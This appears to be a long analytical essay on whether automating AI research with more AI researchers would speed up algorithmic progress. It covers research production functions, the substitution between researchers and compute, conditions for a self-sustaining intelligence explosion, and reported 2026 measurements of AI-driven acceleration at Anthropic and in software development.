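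Kraus also points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced strong models with modest computing power, as an example of what talent can do, but there is no company with the same chips and ordinary staff to compare it with.

Even if it included all the unpublished work, a study of moves into industry would have trouble separating the effect of the move from the effect of more computing power. A professor who joins a leading laboratory gets far more compute as well as new colleagues and a new employer. If their research then speeds up, the extra compute may explain more of the change than the move itself. To measure what one more researcher adds, a study would have to change the number of researchers while holding compute constant.

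## How much faster would research go with many more researchers and the same compute?

Without an experiment that holds compute constant, economists use a research production function, a formula that relates the pace of research progress to researchers, computing power and past discoveries. The choice of formula makes little difference for one more worker, the case the visa studies cover, but a large difference if a company automates research and adds the equivalent of thousands of people at once without a matching increase in chips.

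### Building the formula

In this work, progress usually means a rise in algorithmic efficiency, which the formulas call *A*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a formula that, in slightly different symbols, looks like this:

yearly gain in *A* = θ × *F*(*L*, *K*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the number of researchers, *K* is the compute they have for experiments, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The function *F* combines researchers and compute into one quantity, research effort.

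The exponent λ sets the parallelisation penalty. Twice as many researchers working at once do less than twice the useful work, because some of them try the same idea and others have to wait for a colleague's result. If λ is 0.7, doubling research effort multiplies the yearly gain by about 1.6, and 100 times the effort multiplies it by 25. If λ is 1, there is no penalty.

The last term, β, describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the pace of progress as a growth rate:

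pace = θ × *F*(*L*, *K*)^λ ÷ *A*^β

If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the pace that a given research effort can sustain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that AI researchers have already used up easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data. Outside AI, the best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite its finding that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

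If a 1 per cent increase in researchers raises research effort by *s* per cent, it raises the pace of research by λ*s* per cent. The elasticity of pace to the number of researchers is therefore λ*s*, or 0.35 if λ is 0.7 and *s* is 0.5.

Nobody outside the companies can observe *s* directly, but it can be roughly estimated from spending. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $1 billion on compute, so that 1 per cent more of either costs $10 million. If the extra researchers added 0.7 per cent to research effort and the extra compute only 0.3 per cent, the laboratory should move money from compute to researchers until an extra $10 million spent on either adds the same amount. At that point, if doubling both inputs doubles research effort, each input's elasticity equals its share of the spending.

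The resulting values of *s* vary a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets *s* at 0.7 because staff account for about 70 per cent of all US research and development spending. For AI models, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training.

The method also assumes that the laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants. Suppose it spends $1 billion on researchers and $1 billion on chips, but the chips are worth $3 billion to it and no supplier will sell it more. Compute's true share is then three quarters, so *s* is 0.25 rather than the 0.5 that spending implies. A shortage of good researchers would instead make the estimate of *s* too low. Companies have published little about their spending, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now covers how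 the company allocates its compute.

### Two formulas that agree today

Even an exact value of *s* would not be enough to predict the effect of a large increase in researchers. Here are two possible versions of *F*, with today's researchers and compute both set to 1:

Cobb-Douglas: *F* = *L*^0.5 × *K*^0.5

Bottleneck: *F* = 2 ÷ (1/*L* + 1/*K*)

Cobb-Douglas, the standard formula in economics, has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. The bottleneck formula weights the two inputs equally and has a σ of 0.5. In both, *s* is 0.5 today. The table shows the pace of research when only the number of researchers changes, assuming no parallelisation penalty.

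| Researchers, relative to today | Pace with Cobb-Douglas | Pace with the bottleneck formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.00499 | 1.00498 |
| 1.1 | 1.049 | 1.048 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.00 |

Under the bottleneck formula, adding researchers can never make research more than twice as fast. Suppose a project takes a month of thinking and then a month of waiting for experiments to run. With 100 times the researchers, the thinking takes a few hours, but the experiments still take a month, so the project finishes in about half the time. Cobb-Douglas instead assumes that researchers can keep finding ways to need less compute, for example by designing smaller experiments or stopping failed ones sooner.

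A study that adds one worker can't distinguish between these formulas. The experiment in the previous section, which gives one extra researcher to teams of ten, needs 1,600 teams in each group to detect a gain of 5 per cent. It would need nearly three million teams in each group to distinguish a gain of 4.9 per cent from one of 4.8 per cent. Doubling the size of the teams would be much more informative, since the two formulas then predict gains of 41 and 33 per cent, but the experiment would still need about 600 teams in each group. The intervals around the elasticities from the visa lotteries are several times wider than the gaps between these predictions.

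With a parallelisation penalty of 0.7, 100 times the researchers give 5 times the pace under Cobb-Douglas and 1.6 times under the bottleneck formula.

Values of σ between 0.5 and 1 give results in between. All rows below use *s* = 0.5 today, equal weights and no penalty.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Pace with 10,000 times | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
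| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The ceiling falls quickly as σ drops below 1, but a high ceiling has little effect until the workforce is enormous. The ceiling also depends on *s*. When σ is 0.5, it equals 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), which is 3.3 if *s* is 0.7 and 1.5 if *s* is a third.

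### Equipment that comes with the worker

A firm that wins a visa can usually buy its new employee the same equipment as its other employees have. If a start-up has ten engineers, each with a workstation and $20,000 a year of rented computing power, the eleventh will probably get the same. Researchers and equipment then both rise by 10 per cent. Research effort also rises by 10 per cent under both formulas, because each doubles its output when both inputs double. The measured elasticity is therefore 1, but it would be 0.5 if the firm could not buy more equipment.

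So a visa study could find an elasticity near 1 even if the elasticity at fixed compute were 0.5, and its estimate gives no information about σ. The gap between the two elasticities may be even wider in the start-up study, because winning firms also raised more outside money and presumably spent some of it on equipment.

Suppose a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips has 1,000 researchers, each producing one unit of progress a year, and hires one more. The newcomer takes a small slice of compute from each colleague and produces nearly one unit. Under Cobb-Douglas, each colleague then produces about 0.0005 less, which adds up to half a unit, so the laboratory gains only half of what the newcomer seems to produce. Comparing the newcomer's record with a colleague's would not reveal this loss.

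Automated researchers make the compute shortage worse because they also run on chips. If a laboratory used half of its experiment compute to run 100 times as many researchers as it has now, the pace of research would be about 7 times today's under Cobb-Douglas, but slightly below today's, at 0.995 times, under the bottleneck formula. Companies already face this choice. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1 per cent at the start.

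### Two estimates that point opposite ways

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy a lot more compute per researcher. In a model where companies minimise costs, σ is the percentage rise in compute per researcher for each 1 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute.

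They first estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute very good substitutes. But experiments have to be larger when the leading models are larger, so they then measured research compute by the number of near-frontier training runs it could support. The estimate fell to -0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

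The same purchases can give very different values of σ, depending on whether we count compute or near-frontier experiments. Suppose pay stays constant, the price of compute falls to a quarter of its previous level, and a company buys ten times as much compute per researcher. Purchases have risen by more than the price has fallen, so σ is about 1.7. But if the leading training runs have also become 20 times larger, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much as before, and the company can run only half as many per researcher. Purchases have halved in response to a fivefold price rise, so σ is about 0.4.

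Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. If raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed enormously. But the near-frontier version relies on worse data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, which could badly distort the estimate if the real number changed.

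The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

With 27 yearly observations, the estimates would be fragile even with good data. Companies also bought more chips in those years partly for reasons other than price: they became convinced that larger models would work better, and investors gave them the money to build them. That probably made the raw-compute estimate of σ too high.

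Later work has not resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and offer no new estimate. Tadepalli's model uses a σ of 0.61, but this is the elasticity between research *tasks*, such as writing code and choosing what to test, and the model leaves out experiment compute. Some forecasters assume a value. One widely discussed model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, a Cobb-Douglas form that fixes σ at 1.

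Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the managers would have to know whether doubling their staff would speed them up by 33 or 41 per cent, which seems difficult.

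### Will compute hold research back?

Intuitively, fixed compute would limit the speedup from adding researchers. Researchers can't work out in advance which changes to an AI model will help, so they have to run experiments, and experiments need chips. Past a certain point, adding researchers would only make the wait for chips longer.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, based an argument on US manufacturing, where economists estimate a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital. If AI research were similar, Epoch argued, an acceleration driven only by better software would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, reconstructs the argument with the formula above. At that value of σ, an unlimited number of perfect researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold.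 Other estimates from the wider economy put the maximum speedup between 2 and about 100 times.

Davidson disagrees. His best reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Someone who expects a bottleneck could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and better algorithms don't allow more of those. But the number of near-frontier experiments that the world's chips could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This counts heavily against the idea that only near-frontier experiments matter. It is weaker evidence that researchers could do without extra compute, because total compute rose steeply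 over the same years.

The manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. Davidson calls it a heroic extrapolation to use them to predict the effect of 10,000 times as many researchers. Long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever is abundant. Human managers might take years to reorganise research around a huge workforce, whereas AI systems that think quickly might need only weeks. This is speculative, but it means the short-run figures are probably too low.

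Davidson also argues that estimates based on adding workers are poor evidence about the effect of smarter ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times faster. If that is right, better staff alone would already bring research to the maximum speed that Epoch's σ implies for an infinite number of workers, so the real σ must be higher. However, this argument relies on only eight guesses.

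He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. According to the equal-weights table, 100 times as many researchers would then make research 6 to 10 times faster, before any parallelisation penalty. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a very large software-driven jump, which he defines as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

More recently, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier. Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little, according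 to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

These statements show that a shortage of compute for the final training run hasn't been holding Anthropic back much, but they don't show the same for experiments, which may use most of a laboratory's research compute. The researchers who found better algorithms also had more and more chips to test them on. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

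### When faster research feeds on itself

So far the number of researchers has been a given. If AI systems do the research, it depends on past research, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Put *L* proportional to *A* in the formula and leave out experiment compute for the moment. The pace is then proportional to

*A*^λ ÷ *A*^β = *A*^(λ − β)

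If λ is larger than β, the pace rises as *A* rises, and progress keeps accelerating with no more chips and no more people. If λ is smaller, each gain is harder to get than the last by more than the extra researchers can make up for, and progress slows. Economists usually write the condition as

*r* = λ ÷ β > 1

where *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. At an *r* of 1.5, doubling the effort so far makes efficiency 2.8 times as high, which pays for the next doubling of effort with some to spare. At 0.7, it makes efficiency only 1.6 times as high.

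Bringing experiment compute back in changes the condition, and Whitfill and Wu work out how:

| How researchers and fixed compute combine | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| Good substitutes (σ above 1) | λ > β |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ equal to 1) | λ*s* > β |
| Poor substitutes (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

A β below zero would mean that ideas become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone would then already produce an explosion. So if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, the acceleration has to end eventually, although with a σ of 0.91 the end could be very far off.

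Davidson's argument about experiments matters even more here. If each gain in efficiency also lets a laboratory run proportionally more useful experiments, researchers and experiments grow together, and research effort grows in step with *A* whatever σ is. The condition is then λ > β again. Much of the dispute over compute is therefore about whether small experiments on efficient models can replace large ones.

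### Is the condition met?

The usual estimate of *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. This works if progress has been steady, because the growing inputs must then have exactly offset the growing difficulty.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. They list other estimates of the efficiency gain of up to tenfold a year, which would give an *r* of about 2.1. With Cobb-Douglas and an *s* of 0.5, the test is whether *r* × *s* exceeds 1. The product is 0.5 for the lower *r* and 1.05 for the higher one, so published numbers can support either answer.

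Earlier studies were just as divided. Whitfill and Wu report that *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found that λ may exceed β, with imperfect and mixed evidence across kinds of software. Eth and Davidson then made *r* the central quantity in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson later wrote that returns look comfortably high enough for such an explosion if compute isn't a hard limit. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

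All the estimates of *r* rely on data from years when training runs were growing, and some algorithms help much more at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example. A company's new model takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and last year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company trained a model using the new algorithms and only last year's 10^25 operations, the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so the gain without extra compute is 2.5-fold.

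In the example, the bias lowers the growth rate, and so *r*, by about a quarter. Davidson considers a bias of this size minor, but it matters a lot if the true value of *r* is close to 1. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale *because* they were scaling up. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on large scale.

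Tadepalli splits the condition into two parts. AI must produce more research per chip (efficiency) and become able to do a larger share of research tasks (capability). Neither can make up for the other. If AI did half of all research tasks instantly and people did the rest, Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 between tasks would limit research to about six times what people could do alone. If AI did 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times, but reaching it would take a vast supply of AI labour.

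Each part has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so 49 per cent is probably too high if such a shortage is likely.

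Cunningham and colleagues tried a different test, based on how much research speeds up as models improve. They measured improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Assuming an *r* of 1 and the past link between compute and the index, they calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, so meeting that condition would have required productivity to rise about tenfold. The company's engineers reported in a survey that they had become four times as productive, but even if they were right, that would be only 9 per cent a point.

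The researchers think the true figure was lower than 9 per cent over that period but is rising. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its results in November 2026. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises them. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it in the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence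 that the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The 80 per cent depends on how researchers and compute work together. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, if AI doubles research labour, the pace rises by 46 per cent with compute fixed and doubles if compute doubles too. In the second case, AI labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the acceleration, and the extra chips for the rest. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is below half. The same problem arises when the start-up buys its eleventh engineer a workstation, because some of the extra output comes from the workstation.

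Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace does not show that the acceleration will compound. That depends on what would happen with people and chips held fixed, and if Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's research compute was growing along with its AI labour.

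## Is an automated researcher equivalent to one more hire?

In the previous section's formulas, an automated researcher is one more unit of labour, interchangeable with a person. But an AI system differs from a new hire in ways that change how much each additional unit adds. Some of these differences barely matter for the first automated researcher but matter a great deal for the ten-thousandth.

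### Adding copies instead of people

Two people hired in the same week have different training and different blind spots, but two copies of a model share theirs. Suppose a training method has a subtle flaw, and each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it. Ten independent reviewers would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. Ten copies that always notice the same things would miss it 70 per cent of the time, no better than one. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because different instructions and some randomness make their answers vary. If a company averages the judgements of *n* copies, they are worth this many independent ones:

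*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between the copies' errors is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent judges and a thousand are worth 5. Shared errors therefore lower the value of an extra copy relative to an extra person, and the loss grows quickly as copies are added. A small compensation is that correcting a bad habit in the model corrects it in every copy.

Automated researchers also use chips that could run experiments, so they are worth less where chips are scarce. Under the bottleneck formula, diverting those chips cancelled the whole gain from 100 times as many researchers.

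An automated researcher is worth more if it thinks faster than a person. Suppose a project has ten steps, each needing a day of thinking and a day of running an experiment, and each step depends on the previous result. One person needs 20 days, and hiring nine more people doesn't help much. A model that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 11 days. Speed avoids much of the loss from dividing work among more people, though it can't shorten the experiments.

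A company can also add thousands of copies in a day, with no recruitment, training or visas. The thousandth copy is as capable as the first, which is probably not true of the thousandth human hire. But because copies are so easy to add, the company has a reason to keep adding them until the value of the next one only covers the cost of its chips, however valuable the first few were.

How much an AI system's uneven ability matters depends on who does the rest of the work. A person hired as a researcher can usually do the whole job at some level, while an AI system may write code very quickly but choose projects badly. Such a system is worth less than a hire when it works alone, but may be worth more when someone else plans and checks the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most of the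 planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about execution. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. Scientists seem to divide their work in a similar way. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which describes an analysis of 207,049 research sessions, reports that they use Claude most for tasks it already does well, not for the problems they call hardest.

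### Programmers with and without AI

In the best-known early experiment on AI and skilled work, run in the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. With AI they took 19 per cent longer (95 per cent interval 2 to 39 per cent). They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. The slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed so much, but the programmers' misjudgement is still relevant because several estimates of AI's effect rely on people's own reports.

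METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). That works out at about 22 and 4 per cent more tasks an hour, but both intervals include no change.

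METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. One participant reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If the returning programmers held back one task in ten, and AI would have cut the time on those tasks by 90 per cent, the true saving would be about 25 per cent instead of 18, or more if the missing tasks were longer than the others.

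Timing was also a problem. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent did their task, so they couldn't easily say how long the task had taken. METR decided to change the design.

Even a perfect version of this trial would measure the output of a person using a tool. A gain of 22 per cent means that 100 programmers do the work of 122, so the AI is equivalent to at most 22 hires, and only for the kind of task in the trial.

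### Choosing the next experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models directly with human researchers. They wrote eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model or defending a model against hostile prompts. A person or a model described each experiment in words, and a separate AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so the researcher's coding ability made no difference. Each attempt had 40 hours of chip time and five days overall.

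The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two tried each problem, and the best attempt served as the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models six times on each problem and calculated how much chip time each needed to match a given score. If the expert used 40 hours and the model used 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

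Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, an earlier model, had a multiplier of 0.07. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The human standard was the best of about three attempts, so the gap with a typical expert is probably larger.

In the research production function, choosing better experiments works like adding compute. If the factor of 2.3 held throughout a laboratory with no new chips, the pace of research would rise to about 1.5 times today's under Cobb-Douglas and 1.4 times under the bottleneck formula. The ceiling in the bottleneck formula would also rise, from 2 to 4.6. A laboratory with plenty of researchers and too few chips gains almost nothing from more labour, but it could gain a lot from better judgement about which experiments to run.

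The 2.3 multiplier probably wouldn't hold throughout a laboratory, because the problems use one chip, give quick feedback and come with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That overstates the loss, because the experts it competed against had seen the scores, and with only four problems the fall wasn't statistically significant. If Opus 5.5 lost the same proportion, it would be about level with the best expert.

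The models' final results also improved more slowly than their efficiency. A measure of final answer quality, regardless of compute, doubled every 14.6 months without accelerating. So the newest models reach an expert's score much sooner than their predecessors, but exceed it by less than the multiplier might suggest.

In the transcripts, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and a thousand copies with this habit would mistake noise for progress in the same way.

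None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented component. The models tuned known recipes, combined published parts or, less often, modified one. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, and 72 per cent of their submissions were combinations of known parts. The problems may not require invention, in which case the test can't show whether models are capable of it.

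It also leaves out the choice of problem. Anthropic tests that kind of judgement separately with TASTE, which has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that experienced researchers agree with the test's preferred answers only about 77 per cent of the time, so it is hard to say what a good score would be.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, most of it pay. The 40 hours of chip time cost $100 at the study's prices, which leaves about $180 for running AI models, including the one that wrote the code. On these small problems, running those models cost more than the experiments. A laboratory would pay less than the public price for its own models, and its experiments are much larger, so those models would probably take a smaller share of its chips.

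Extra thinking can also replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working while its experiments ran, it wrote down predictions and conditions for stopping early. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute, though the interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no gain. The total cost rose by 53 per cent.

When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its estimated probability that improving research judgement alone would set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that progress on problems that use one chip carries over to frontier research.

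### What the laboratories reported

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a speed-up from AI that was significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

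METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July 2026 models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra reports that a few days before the review appeared, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

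Some of the company's earlier evidence came from a staff survey, which METR (2026) had criticised in May for its small sample, coarse questions and wording. METR also pointed to its own research on how badly people judge how much AI speeds up their work.

METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled relied more on benchmarks. The company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not extend to messier work.

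A doubled pace doesn't mean that AI has doubled the research staff. If AI caused 80 per cent of the speed-up, as METR tentatively estimates, it raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. The table shows how much research labour would have to grow to do the same with compute fixed. The second row uses a share of 50 per cent, a little above Tadepalli's estimate.

| AI's share of the speed-up | Labour needed, Greenblatt's formula | Labour needed, bottleneck formula |
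|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.9 times | 9 times |
| 50% | 2.1 times | 3 times |

The AI systems could be worth one to eight extra researchers for each person already there. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute.

Counting the code an automated researcher writes doesn't show whether it is equivalent to one more hire. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the amount of useful code only up to a limit, which is a doubling for someone who used to spend half their time coding. If a company writes far more code than that, much of it is probably for things that weren't worth coding before. Kwa says others at METR disagree.

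### More code, fewer extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of the programmer's earlier output.

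| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a shared project) | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

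Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by about 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Some of the increase may have come from people adopting tools when they were about to be busy. Programmers who adopted Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, also made 23 per cent more commits. Among the interactive agents, the gain in releases was 29 per cent for Claude Code and close to zero for the other two.

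These figures give a rough end-to-end elasticity of releases with respect to coding activity. For changes this large, a ratio of logarithms is more suitable than a ratio of percentages:

ln(1.305) ÷ ln(2.79) = 0.26

If we treat the estimates as independent, the statistical uncertainty in releases gives a range of about 0.19 to 0.33. The calculation assumes that a commit represents as much work as before, which is reasonable because the average number of lines per commit didn't fall. It also assumes that a release is worth as much as before, which can't be tested with these data. And it assumes that autonomous agents added no releases, because the researchers couldn't measure any. Leaving those agents out gives 0.30. Releases take time, so 30 weeks may be too short to capture all of them.

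A human programmer would write code, review it and help to release it. If one more programmer adds as many releases as the average one, the elasticity of releases with respect to the number of programmers is 1. On that assumption, 100 programmers with these AI tools produced as much extra code as 180 more people would have, but only as many extra releases as 30 more people would have. Each programmer's worth of extra code therefore added about a sixth as many releases as a hire would have.

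Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They fitted it to the autocomplete results and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which makes them very poor substitutes. If one stage's output rises by a factor *A* and human effort doesn't change, the next stage's output rises by

[0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

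With unlimited code, the next stage can grow by at most 59 per cent. After all five later stages, releases can grow by at most about 9 per cent. Autocomplete already produces roughly that gain, so in this model a better autocomplete would add almost nothing. Agents add more because they also do part of the later work, such as preparing pull requests.

In app stores, extra releases didn't lead to more use. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but use of each month's new apps in the three months after release did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

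The 0.26 figure is for software, not research, so it can't simply go into a formula for AI progress. But AI research has a similar chain of steps, from an idea through code, an experiment and its interpretation to a better model. If an automated researcher sped up only the early steps, some of the gain would probably be lost in the later ones, as it is in software.

### Ideas that nobody has tested

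Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Most put that time into more research. If they work 40 hours a week, saving seven lets them do about a fifth more, which would make AI worth roughly one extra hire for every five scientists.

But 41 per cent also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. If a biologist can test only 20 proteins a year, proposing 200 instead of 40 helps only if the 20 chosen for testing are better.

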